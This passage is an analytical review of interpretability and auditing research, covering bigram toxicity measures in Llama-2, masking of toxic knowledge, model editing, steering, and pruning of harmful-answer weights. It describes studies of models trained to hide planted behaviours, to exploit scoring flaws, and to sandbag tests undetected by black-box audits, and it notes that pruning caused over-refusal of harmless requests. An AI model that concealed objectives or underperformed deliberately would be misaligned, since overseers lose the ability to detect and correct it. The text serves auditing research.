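where $Q$ is a set of token pairs with toxic meanings, which they build from a list of keywords, and $P$ is the probability in the extracted bigram table. For example, if $Q$ held only "filthy liar" and "stupid fool", with probabilities of 0.020 and 0.014, the toxic mass would be 0.034. Since the pairs can have different first words, the sum isn't itself a probability and could exceed 1.

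They compare it with two measures of what the models write. ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups, gives a score for how much toxic text a model produces. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings, and Chen and colleagues used a subset that is especially likely to lead to toxic continuations. They put short pieces of increasingly explicit text in front of these openings and had a separate classifier judge the results:

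| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen score | 21.25 | 0.0 |
| Toxic mass | 0.03445 | 0.03377 |
| Toxic continuations, no added text | 38% | 23% |
| Very mild added text | 49% | 35% |
| Medium | 64% | 64% |
| Hard | 88% | 84% |

The ToxiGen score fell to zero, but toxic mass fell by only 2%. Chat training cut toxic continuations by 15 percentage points with no added text, not at all under the medium condition, and by 4 points under the hardest. Chen and colleagues conclude that RLHF "appears to mask rather than erase toxic knowledge", and that this can be seen in the bigram table without a benchmark.

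Toxic mass can be computed without prompts, but it depends on a list of words and is hard to interpret without knowing that list. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, so a table that gave every token the same probability, and therefore contained no knowledge, would reach a toxic mass of 0.034 with about 1,100 pairs. With 50 pairs, the same total would mean that the model strongly favours some of them, and one common pair could account for nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of pairs or state which of the bigram paths they used.

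### A second pair of figures

In the slides for their conference talk, Chen and colleagues give a toxic mass of 0.102 for Llama-2-7B and 0.093 for the chat model, a fall of 9%. The paper has given 0.03445 and 0.03377 since its first version. The other numbers in the comparison are the same in both, and neither the paper nor the slides explain the discrepancy.

The slides' figure is 2.96 times the paper's for one model and 2.75 times for the other. A different word list or choice of paths could account for this, but rounding could not, and a change of units would give the same ratio for both models. If the slides use the paper's pairs and some additional ones, the additional pairs would account for about 0.068 before chat training and 0.059 after, a fall of 12%, or six times the relative fall among the original pairs.

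Neither fall is close to the drop in the ToxiGen score, so the general conclusion still holds. But an auditor who used toxic mass to compare two chat models, or to check a developer's claim of improvement, would need to know which choices change the result from 2% to 9%.

### Would the table register removal?

A jet bigram score uses only one token of context. If chat training mainly changes how the model responds to longer contexts, for instance by teaching it to recognise a hostile request and answer differently, a bigram table could stay the same whether the training masked toxic knowledge or removed it.

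Suppose three parts of a model contribute to the logit of an insult in some context: the direct path, a group of components that have learned when people use the insult, and a group that suppresses it.

| Model | Direct path | Learned use | Suppression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| After masking | 2 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| After removal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The direct path contributes 2 in every row, so its bigram table is the same for all three models. The total logit is the same for the two trained models and different for the untrained one. To tell the trained models apart, an auditor has to disrupt the suppression, which would raise the logit to 5 in the masked model and leave it at 2 in the other trained model.

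The explicit prompts are an attempt at such a disruption, and their results support the masking account better than the table does. A model that had lost the ability to write toxic text shouldn't produce it 84% of the time under any prompt. However, the prompts also supply toxic words and a toxic tone. An induction head could copy the words, and a model that has learned to continue text in the same style could match the tone, with little help from stored associations. Chen and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used either. With 100 per model, the standard error of the difference between 88% and 84% would be about 5 points, so the true gap could be zero or well over 10.

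The way many developers fine-tune makes the problem worse. They often train small add-on matrices for the attention and MLP blocks and leave the embedding, unembedding and final normalisation unchanged. The table for the direct path must then stay the same, whatever the model has learned. If the 2% change in Llama-2-7B-chat comes from the direct path, that model wasn't fine-tuned this way. But an auditor would have to check which parts of a model were trained before drawing conclusions from an unchanged table.

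The measures also differ in what they count as toxic. ToxiGen includes implicit hate speech, which can insult a group without using any offensive word, so a list of keywords can't capture it. Conversely, some toxic pairs may record only how the model spells an offensive word, since most of the printed Llama-2 bigrams are two halves of a single word, such as "trustees" and "systematically". A chat model needs this spelling information to recognise an insult in a user's message and refuse to repeat it, so a developer might reasonably want toxic mass to stay the same.

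### Conditional probabilities hide avoidance

Toxic mass uses the probability of the second token given the first, so it leaves out how often the model writes the first. Suppose Llama-2 writes *filthy* once in 1,000 tokens and follows it with *liar* 2% of the time. If chat training makes *filthy* 100 times rarer and changes nothing else, the phrase also becomes 100 times rarer, but the pair still contributes 0.02 to the toxic mass.

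We have reason to expect something like this, because training changes a token's row mainly when that token occurs in the text. In chat training, the answers that people prefer will rarely contain *filthy*, so the model gets little direct pressure to change what follows it. If the toxic mass hardly changes, that may mean only that such tokens rarely appeared in chat training.

Chen and colleagues could deal with this by weighting each bigram by the frequency of its first token, as they did for OLMo-7B. For a chat model, that frequency should come from the model's own answers, though the measure would then require sampling.

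### Refusal mass

Chen and colleagues also measured the mass of pairs related to refusing a request, and report that it "rises more clearly than toxic mass disappears". This partly answers the objection that a table without context can't show the effects of chat training. If the refusal mass rose, bigram tables can show some of those effects, and the near-constant toxic mass isn't simply the result of a measure that never changes. The CodeLlama lists also suggest that the tables can change with training, since their top entries differ from Llama-2's.

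The reply does show that the tables respond to phrases the training encouraged, but the masking claim depends on their responding to phrases the training *discouraged*, which are harder to shift. An answer that begins "I cannot" directly trains the model to write *cannot* after *I*, a very common token, while an answer that avoids insults gives it no practice with the rows for insults. Refusal mass would therefore rise more clearly than toxic mass falls, even if the chat model had lost most of its ability to write hate speech.

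Refusal mass and toxic mass may also come from different paths. Chen and colleagues show refusal mass for the MLP paths but don't state whether toxic mass comes from the same ones. If toxic mass comes from the direct path alone, the comparison is between two parts of the model as well as two kinds of phrase.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

A set of neutral pairs would show whether the 2% fall is specific to toxic language. A researcher could match each toxic pair with a harmless one that has a similar probability and an equally common first token, then compute the mass of each set in both models. If the neutral mass also fell by 2%, chat training would have shifted the whole table slightly, with no particular effect on toxic pairs. If the neutral mass stayed the same, the 2% fall would be a real but small effect on toxic pairs. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

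The other missing control is a model that never learned much toxic language because its developers filtered the training text. Masked knowledge is still present in the model, so toxic mass should be clearly lower in a model without that knowledge. If a filtered model with the same design as Llama-2-7B had a toxic mass of 0.005, the chat model's 0.03377 would be good evidence that it kept most of the toxic language the base model had learned. If the filtered model scored 0.033, toxic mass would mostly reflect ordinary vocabulary and would reveal little about either model. Giving the filtered model the same explicit prompts would also show how much toxic text a model can produce from the words in the prompt alone.

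Training a new model of this size is expensive, but two much smaller models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, would be enough to check the measure. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on toxic text and seeing whether the toxic mass rises would be even cheaper.

### Preference training in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied the same question by tracing how training changed the model's computation. They made GPT-2 medium's output less toxic using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate model to score them.

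Before training, they found MLP neurons whose output vectors promote toxic words. A neuron in an MLP block adds to the residual stream

$$\sigma(k \cdot x)\, v$$

where $x$ is the block's input, $k$ is a vector that determines when the neuron activates, $v$ is the vector it adds, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors $v$. It made small changes throughout the network that together shifted $x$, so that these neurons activated less.

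Suppose $\sigma$ is a ReLU and $k \cdot x$ is 2 before training. The neuron then adds $2v$. If the shift lowers $k \cdot x$ to −1, the neuron adds nothing, although neither $k$ nor $v$ has changed. A researcher who read only the vectors would still find the toxic words, even though they had gone from the outputs. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's toxic abilities without removing them. They then restored the toxic behaviour by scaling up a few of the vectors that determine when the neurons activate.

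Reversing the bypass restored the behaviour, which is much better evidence for masking than a sum of bigram probabilities. It also makes the masking explanation for Llama-2-chat more plausible, though GPT-2 medium is about twenty times smaller and Meta used a different training method.

The result does not support using the bigram table to detect masking. Chen and colleagues compute an MLP's table from bare embeddings, without the shift that earlier blocks produce, so the table would miss the change that mattered in GPT-2. It would correctly show that the toxic associations remained, but an auditor could not tell from it whether the rest of the model still used them.

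### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Comparing internal states on real text avoids this problem, because the states include everything that attention has brought in. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for models that other researchers had fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same texts and averaged the difference between their residual streams:

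$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right]$$

Minder and colleagues took the differences from the first few tokens of ordinary texts $x_n$ that had no connection to the fine-tuning. Even so, the differences had a strong constant bias related to the subject of the fine-tuning. When they decoded $\bar\delta$ into tokens, many were words from that subject. When they added a multiple of it to the model's residual stream, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

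In a test of whether the decoded differences help an investigator, an AI agent that could see them identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more successfully than agents that could only prompt the model.

The advantage may depend on how narrow the training was. Minder and colleagues suspect the bias comes from overfitting, since a model trained only on texts about baking can lower its loss by making baking words more likely everywhere. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the bias. Chat training covers many subjects, so it may not produce this bias. A developer could also mix in ordinary text on purpose to hide a change.

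A bigram comparison might also detect a constant bias of this sort if training stored it in the embeddings, unembedding or MLPs, because the bias would raise the same words in every row of the table. Nobody has reported trying this on these models. The bigram table needs no data, but that is only a small advantage here, because the activation method can run both models on any text.

### Models with planted behaviours

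Auditors need to know how often a method finds a problem they weren't told about. Researchers measure this by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking investigators to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model trained to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and failed. The experiment shows that access helps, but not that internal tools made the difference, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

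*AuditBench* (2026) separates the effects of different tools more carefully. It contains 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, some obvious and some subtle. The models are also trained not to confess to these behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model with a chosen set of tools, and running the same agent with different tools shows how much each one contributes.

Internal tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with *black-box* tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools did well in separate tests but did not make the agent more successful, which the creators call a tool-to-agent gap.

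This gap matters for n-gram tables, whose supporters have so far tested them only in isolation. A list can contain the right clue and still not help an investigator who has to find it among a thousand irrelevant entries and then decide what to do with it. Chen and colleagues already knew that CodeLlama had trained on code when they noticed `**kwargs` in its list.

Success in *AuditBench* also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The agent found it more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in those trained on demonstrations, and training the models more thoroughly not to confess made it harder to find. A high success rate on one set of planted behaviours therefore doesn't carry over to behaviours that arise in another way, including those that nobody planted.

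Black-box methods have also failed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests, and another team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Black-box methods failed because the models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Methods that used the models' internal states looked more promising, but they also raised false alarms about honest models. The title of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) states another such failure, for models that secretly favour someone in a narrow set of situations. Prompting can reveal a behaviour only if the investigator tries a prompt that triggers it, and they may never think of one.

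A complete table could in principle help here because it covers every token, including those an investigator wouldn't try. Chen and colleagues hope to develop search tools that systematically detect unwanted associations or leaked private content. A bigram table could expose a planted behaviour in which one rare token directly triggers another, but not biased advice that a model gives whenever a conversation turns to a particular company, because no pair of neighbouring tokens defines that situation.

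*AuditBench* released its models and agent, so researchers could test whether extracted structures help an audit. They would extract bigram tables from each model and its original version, give the agent the pairs that changed most, and compare its success with and without them. They would also need models with harmless fine-tuning, because any training changes some entries. If only one harmless pair in a million changed as much as the planted pair, a table the size of Llama-2's would give the agent about 1,000 false leads.

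## Evidence from steering and editing: can an extracted structure change behaviour?

An auditor who finds an unwanted entry in an n-gram table will usually want to change the model. Chen and colleagues removed whole MLPs and attention heads, but they did not edit an n-gram path, and they mention guiding interventions only as a possible future use of their method. No later study appears to have edited such a path and measured the effect on the model's outputs, although one would be easy to miss because it might not mention jets. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on single neurons, learned features, simplified copies of a model and small sets of weights.

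### What a usable handle has to do

Suppose a developer wants OLMo-7B to stop writing "at least" and finds a change to the weights that makes the phrase rarer. The change should not affect "at home" or "last but not least", and it should work in sentences that the developer didn't use to find it. It should also work better than a simpler method that requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

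The simplest method for word sequences is to block them while the model generates text. Before each step, a program checks whether any candidate token would complete an n-gram on a list of forbidden ones. It sets the probability of those tokens to zero and scales up the rest, as one would after deleting a row from a bigram table. The filter blocks every listed phrase and changes nothing until the model is about to write one.

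The MemFree filter keeps a model from reproducing its training text by blocking any output n-gram that appears there. Ippolito and colleagues described it in 2023 and argued that preventing verbatim copying "gives a false sense of privacy", because a model can get past such a filter by changing a word here and there. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the filter, whereas an edit to the weights remains unless further training removes it.

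A developer could edit a jet path in much the same way, by subtracting the path's score from the logit at each step. This would be a softer version of the filter. Suppose *least* leads the next-best token by 5 logits after "You need at", and the table entry is worth 2. Subtracting it leaves a lead of 3, so *least* is still about 20 times as likely as the next-best token. The table would be useful here only if its scores worked better as penalties than one fixed number for every phrase, and nobody has reported that comparison. The scores also don't measure how much a path contributes in the running model.

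### Installing a new bigram

The closest experiment to editing an n-gram rule adds one to the weights. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the design of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. He then picked random pairs of common tokens, A and B, and tried to make the model predict B after A. The method needs no further training:

1. Find a spare neuron, the one that is least active over a sample of text.
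2. Replace the vector that determines when it activates with the average state that its layer receives when A is the current token, measured relative to other tokens.
3. Replace the vector that it adds to the residual stream with the unembedding vector for B, minus the average unembedding vector.

If A is *at* and B is *noon*, the neuron's input might be 4 after *at* and −3 after other tokens. The model's activation function, GELU, turns these into about 4 and almost 0. If each unit of activation adds 2 to the logit of *noon*, the edit adds about 8 to it after *at* and almost nothing after other tokens, just as raising one cell of a bigram table would.

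Oskin tried this at different depths and strengths, and also tried installing the rule in a single channel of an attention head. The results below are for the weakest strength that worked. Rank 1 means that B is the model's top prediction, and the loss without any edit was 3.173:

| Place of the edit | Rank of B after A | Rank of B elsewhere | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | 578 → 1 | 778 → 782 | 3.181 |
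| Attention channel | 108 → 1 | 826 → 1,142 | 3.501 |

The neuron edit raised the loss by only 0.25%. The attention edit raised it by about 10%, because Oskin had to make that edit much stronger to offset the dilution caused by a head averaging over many positions.

Under a stricter test, an edit passed only if B reached the top ten after A, B was not promoted elsewhere, and the loss rose by less than 10%. Only 32% of the neuron edits and 10% of the attention edits passed. These figures cover all the depths and strengths, including settings strong enough to raise the loss by 50%, so the edits need tuning, and a carefully tuned edit should succeed more often.

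A rule that depends on an earlier token is harder to install, even in a model this small. It needs a new attention head, which marks positions where a chosen token has occurred earlier, and a new neuron two layers later, which detects the mark and promotes the target. Over 24 combinations of tokens, the target's median rank was 29 where the chosen token had occurred and 4,970 elsewhere. For 96% of the combinations, at least one setting brought the target into the top ten, but only 54% had such a setting within the 10% limit on loss.

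These edits meet several of the requirements for a handle, but Oskin chose the rules himself rather than extracting them from the model. The results show that a new n-gram rule can be added to a transformer with little damage. They don't show whether a table of the model's existing n-grams is a good guide to changing those n-grams.

### Turning up components that already exist

Oskin also tested components that training had produced. He read off the tokens that each component's output vector promotes, much as Voita and colleagues did for neurons in OPT. He then multiplied the component's activation by 2, 4 or 8. With a factor of 4, the predicted tokens rose by a median of 0.89, compared with 0.05 for the tokens predicted for other components and −0.02 for random tokens. In 97% of cases, a component's own tokens moved more than another component's.

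Chen and colleagues' removal experiments did not include this kind of comparison between labels. However, part of the result follows from arithmetic. Multiplying a component's activation adds more of the same vector to the residual stream, which must boost the tokens that vector promotes unless later layers counteract it. The experiment shows that later layers mostly do not.

In another test, Oskin activated an existing neuron in layer 10 by adding, at layer 8, the vector it responds to. The token *around*, which this neuron promotes, rose from rank 1,116 to rank 32, a gain of 1,084 places. With the neuron's output removed, the same vector raised *around* only from rank 981 to 869, a gain of 112. The neuron therefore accounted for about 90% of the effect, and the figure across twelve neurons was 86%. However, the intervention raised this neuron's activation by 24 standard deviations, far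 outside its usual range, so the neuron may have little influence on *around* in ordinary text.

### Finding a fact and finding where to edit it

Many editing methods are based on the assumption that the best place to change an association is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using *causal tracing* to locate facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", a researcher corrupts the vectors for *Space Needle* until the model no longer predicts *Seattle*, then restores the original state at one layer. If the model predicts *Seattle* again, that state carried the fact.

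Hase and colleagues then edited facts at different layers and compared the success of the edits with the tracing results. According to Oskin, who cites the study in support of his own approach, tracing accounted for less than 1% of the variation in success, while the choice of layer alone explained 94%. The raw correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative.

Causal tracing finds a place that information normally passes through, but an edit has to be made somewhere it can override the rest of the model. For example, if layer 6 adds 5 to the logit of *Seattle*, an edit to layer 17 that adds 10 to the logit of *Portland* after the same prompt can change the answer without any change to layer 6. Similarly, even if MLP 3 in OLMo-7B does promote "-ing", another MLP might be a better place to make "-ing" rarer. N-gram tables come from weights and causal tracing from activations,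 so the result for tracing may not apply exactly to the tables, but anyone who wants to use a table to choose where to edit would have to test whether that works.

The depth of an edit matters partly because every later layer can respond to it. Oskin added small vectors to the residual stream and compared their direction with that of the resulting change in the final state. The cosine similarity was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2 and between 0.33 and 0.81 for those added before layer 11. Earlier edits also spread more to other positions in the text. For edits at layer 0, the typical change at unedited positions was 40% as large as at edited ones, compared with 4% for edits at layer 11.

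This is a problem for the most obvious way to weaken "at least" in the direct path, altering the embedding of *at*, because the rest of the network depends on that embedding.

The standard method for editing facts is a *rank-one update*, which rewrites an MLP's output matrix $W$ so that one chosen input $k$ produces a chosen output $v$:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

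Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ records which inputs usually occur together, and it steers the update away from common inputs. When Oskin left $C$ out, the update promoted the target 70 times as far in places where it shouldn't. Bringing a target into the top ten raised the loss by 0.068 with a simplified rank-one update and by 0.0016 with the single-neuron edit. This comparison probably favours the single-neuron edit, because Oskin wrote both implementations and the task was to link two tokens, whereas rank-one editing was designed for facts that people can phrase in many ways.

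### Suppressing memorised text

Removing an association is harder than adding one, because the model may produce it through several components. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from continuing a given opening with memorised text. They looked for neurons whose output vectors strongly affect the score of a token in the memorised passage, then changed those vectors without changing what activates the neurons.

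Ideally, the edit would lower the neuron's score for one token $t$ by a chosen amount and leave its scores for all other tokens unchanged. The closest available change to the output vector, by least squares, is

$$\Delta v = \delta\,(WW^\top)^{-1}u_t, \qquad c_t = u_t^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} u_t$$

where $\delta$ is the requested change in score, $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for $t$, and $W$ now contains the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary. The number $c_t$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the request that the edit achieves.

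These fractions add up to the number of dimensions in the residual stream. OLMo-7B has 4,096 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so the average fraction is about 0.08. An editor can change each of the 50,000 entries in a row of a bigram table separately, but a neuron's output vector sets all 50,000 scores with only 4,096 numbers, so changing one score nearly always changes others.

Hakimi and colleagues compensate by requesting a much larger change than they need. With their settings, a neuron that contributed 1 to the target's logit contributes $1 - 21c_t$ after the edit. This is −3.2 if $c_t$ is 0.2, but 0.58 if $c_t$ is 0.02. The formula predicted some of the failures. In a simpler version of the method that edits only one position, none of the 28 edits with a typical $c_t$ below 0.05 prevented recovery of the passage, while more than half of the 256 edits with a typical $c_t$ of at least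 0.2 did.

The main version chooses the positions where an edit should achieve most for its size. Hakimi and colleagues tested it on 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduces, and compared it with REVS, an earlier method that also edits output vectors. After each edit, they generated 21 continuations in different ways and counted a passage as recoverable if any of them came close to the original. They also checked whether the model still predicted the edited tokens correctly in other texts:

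| Method | Updates per passage | Recoverable from the single most likely continuation | Recoverable from any of 21 | Correct uses elsewhere lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, up to 5 updates | 5 | 14.5% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| New method, up to 20 updates | 19 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS | 376 | 12.6% | 32.0% | 4.1% |

REVS looks slightly better than the five-update method when only the most likely continuation is checked, but clearly worse with 21 attempts. Someone who tested an edit with a single prompt and a single answer could therefore pick the wrong method.

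The last column is more worrying because the strongest edit, which suppresses nearly all the passages, also destroys over half of the correct predictions of the same tokens in other contexts. This kind of damage barely shows up in general tests. The five-update method, for example, loses a fifth of those predictions but changes scores on standard tasks by less than 0.4 percentage points.

The damage also builds up as more passages are edited. After 50 passages, the five-update method had raised the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. After 100 passages, the rise averaged 53 and ranged from 1.5 to 108, depending on the order of the edits. The new method outperformed REVS only on OLMo-7B. REVS left fewer passages recoverable on the other three models.

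Hakimi and colleagues mention MemFree but don't list it among the methods they compared. The missing comparison matters because a list of forbidden sequences would prevent exact copies of all 634 passages without changing any weights. To improve on such a list, the edits would have to stop near copies that it misses, or have the advantage that users can't switch them off.

### Removing a cue from a classifier

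Learned features can match the concepts an editor cares about more closely than single tokens do. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's internal states to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

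Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's states into features and measured how much each one affected a classifier. They then read the texts that activated the influential features and switched off those that concerned gender. Afterwards, the classifier relied much more on a person's profession, including for male nurses and female professors.

The obvious alternative is to retrain on a balanced set of biographies, but this requires examples in which gender and profession don't follow the usual pattern. Reading the features removed the need for such examples. This is an advantage over a simple baseline, although the task was an easy one because the unwanted cue was easy to name and the classifier had only one decision to make. An n-gram table would have helped little here, because it lists what follows *she* but has no entry for using *she* as evidence that someone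 is a nurse.

### Steering with features

Researchers can also use a feature to steer the text a model writes. While the model is running, they add the feature's direction $d$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg, and steering is meant to bring trains into the answer. If the steering strength $\alpha$ is too small, the answer is only about eggs, and if it is too large, the model writes about trains without answering the question. An ordinary prompt that asks for both is a hard baseline to beat, since language models are good at following such requests.

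*AxBench* (2025) systematically compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. Its main result, stated in its subtitle, is that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Its materials include prompts for generating plain answers to instructions with a language model, and others for generating answers that include a given concept, even if this makes them somewhat less coherent.

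Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that this underrated sparse autoencoders. They select and label features with a supervised procedure, and report that steering with those features performs close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices. They also report that when they use only the interpretability-based parts of the procedure, the chosen features have a surprisingly strong causal effect on the concepts in their labels.

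Choosing the right feature matters because a feature that responds to a concept may not make the model express it. The *weather* neuron that Voita and colleagues found in OPT activates on *weather* but makes that word less likely to come next. Someone who labelled the neuron from the texts that activate it, then turned it up to get more mentions of *weather*, could get fewer. The improvement that Jørgensen and Hansen report is therefore plausible, but supervised selection needs examples of the desired behaviour, and a developer who has those can also use them to fine-tune the model.

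Golden reports that his exact linear maps can also steer concepts in responses, but each map holds for only one input, so it can't be reused on others.

### Control through a simpler copy

Some of the most reliable control comes from a structure outside the language model. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) generates text by moving between hidden states, each with fixed probabilities for the token it emits and the next state. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023), Zhang, Dang and colleagues trained an HMM on text sampled from a language model, then used it to make that model's output satisfy constraints, such as containing a given keyword.

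The HMM predicts text less well than the language model, but it can look ahead exactly. Let $w_r(z)$ be the probability that keyword $k$ appears within the next $r$ tokens if state $z$ emits the first of them. Then

$$w_r(z) = e_z(k) + \big(1 - e_z(k)\big)\sum_{z'} T(z,z')\,w_{r-1}(z'), \qquad w_0 = 0$$

where $e_z(k)$ is the probability that state $z$ emits the keyword and $T(z,z')$ is the probability of moving from $z$ to $z'$. Either the keyword comes now, or it has to come in the remaining $r - 1$ tokens. A computer can fill in these values quickly for every state, whereas getting the same number from a transformer would mean generating every possible continuation.

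At each step, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, k) \;\propto\; P_{\text{LM}}(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) \times P_{\text{HMM}}(k \text{ appears} \mid \text{text}, \text{next})$$

Suppose the text so far is "The train leaves", two tokens are left, and one of them has to be *noon*:

1. The language model gives *early* a probability of 0.7 and *at* a probability of 0.3.
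2. After *at*, the HMM has a 0.4 chance of being in a state for times, which emits *noon* half the time, and otherwise it is in a state for places, which never does. The chance of *noon* is therefore 0.2. After *early*, it is 0.01.
3. The products are 0.007 for *early* and 0.06 for *at*. Scaled to add up to 1, they become 0.10 and 0.90.
4. With one token left, every token except *noon* would break the constraint, so its probability is zero and the model writes *noon*.

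The result is "The train leaves at noon" 90% of the time and the clumsy "The train leaves early noon" 10% of the time. A simpler program that let the model write freely and then forced the keyword in at the end would produce the clumsy version 70% of the time. Both methods always include the keyword, but the HMM makes the words before it more likely to fit. Ctrl-G, a successor from 2024, accepts any constraint that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one pass through the text, such as several keywords in a given order.

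The HMM imitates the language model's output. The method works even if the HMM's states match nothing inside the transformer and nobody can read them, so its success doesn't show that the extracted structure is faithful or readable. It also requires users to run a second program alongside the model.

In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues suggest that this work could be linked to jet expansions. A bigram table is a special case of an HMM in which each state is the current token. A table extracted from OLMo-7B could replace the HMM in the formula and supply the probability of *noon* after *at* without any sampled text. It would probably predict later tokens less well, because a single token can't carry earlier context as a hidden state can, but comparing the two would directly test whether a table extracted from the model is useful for control.

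### Pruning weights behind harmful answers

An effective change can also consist of weights that nobody has interpreted. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that chat models need in order to comply with harmful requests. They collected harmful answers from versions of the models with their safeguards disabled, and gave each weight $W_{ij}$ the score

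$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

averaged over those answers, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on an answer. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus its score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. They took the weights with the most negative scores, spared those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

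The pruning removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. All three main models, which have 8 to 32 billion weights, then complied much less with a separate set of harmful requests that used several known ways of getting around refusals. Removing weights chosen using one kind of harm also reduced other kinds, which suggests that the models produce them partly through shared components. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up, with the largest drop in following instructions.

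The controls are stronger than in most removal experiments. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of matching size, didn't have the same effect. The size-matched control rules out the possibility that removing any set of large weights would have done the same, which the experiment on bigram subnetworks had left open. The procedure failed to isolate factual knowledge, so it doesn't find a separable set of weights for every ability.

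The pruned models also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. Increased refusal doesn't fully explain the fall in harmful answers, because compliance also dropped when Orgad and colleagues stopped the models from refusing. The models then often produced incoherent text.

Pruning did not remove the underlying knowledge. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful behaviour. This fits the suspicion behind the toxic-mass comparison, that a model can stop producing content while retaining the knowledge behind it. Orgad and colleagues don't claim to have found the full mechanism. They describe the pruned weights as necessary but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

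The method may also depend on earlier safety training. Harmful compliance was easier to separate from other abilities in chat models than in their base models. In a series of OLMo 3 checkpoints, the separation grew gradually, especially after direct preference optimisation. Applying the same pruning to a base model would probably remove more of its general ability.

### Readable but weak, effective but unreadable

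An n-gram entry can be clear and still give little control over the model's behaviour, because it covers only one of many contributions to a prediction. Subtracting a correct entry for "at least" won't suppress the phrase if other components still give *least* a much higher score than the alternatives. Those components may also compensate for the change.

A search for effective weights has the opposite bias. It can combine tens of thousands of small changes across the network, and it keeps whatever works, whether or not a person could describe the resulting set in a sentence. Restricting the search to weights with a clear label would leave fewer combinations to choose from, which could weaken the best result on the examples used in the search but not improve it.

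The side effects of changing a model are harder to predict when people can't read the structure they are changing. Nobody could have predicted the refusals of financial advice from a list of 40,000 weights. Testing revealed them, and there may be other side effects in situations that nobody tested. The output-vector edits are more readable because each one lowers the score of a known token. An editor can therefore expect problems wherever the same neurons help to predict that token, and test those contexts first. But this didn't let anyone predict that the model would still work after 50 edits and break down after 100.

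The missing experiment on n-gram paths could use the same tests. For a few hundred bigrams from OLMo-7B, a researcher would edit the output of the MLP whose table ranks the bigram highest and, as a control, edit a randomly chosen MLP at a similar depth by the same amount. They would then measure, in new sentences, the probability of the second token after the first, of other tokens after the first, and of the second token after other words, and compare the results with those from a blocking list. If editing the random MLP worked just as well, the table would not help in choosing where to edit. If the blocking list suppressed the phrases equally well with less damage, a developer who controls how the model runs would have little reason to edit the path.
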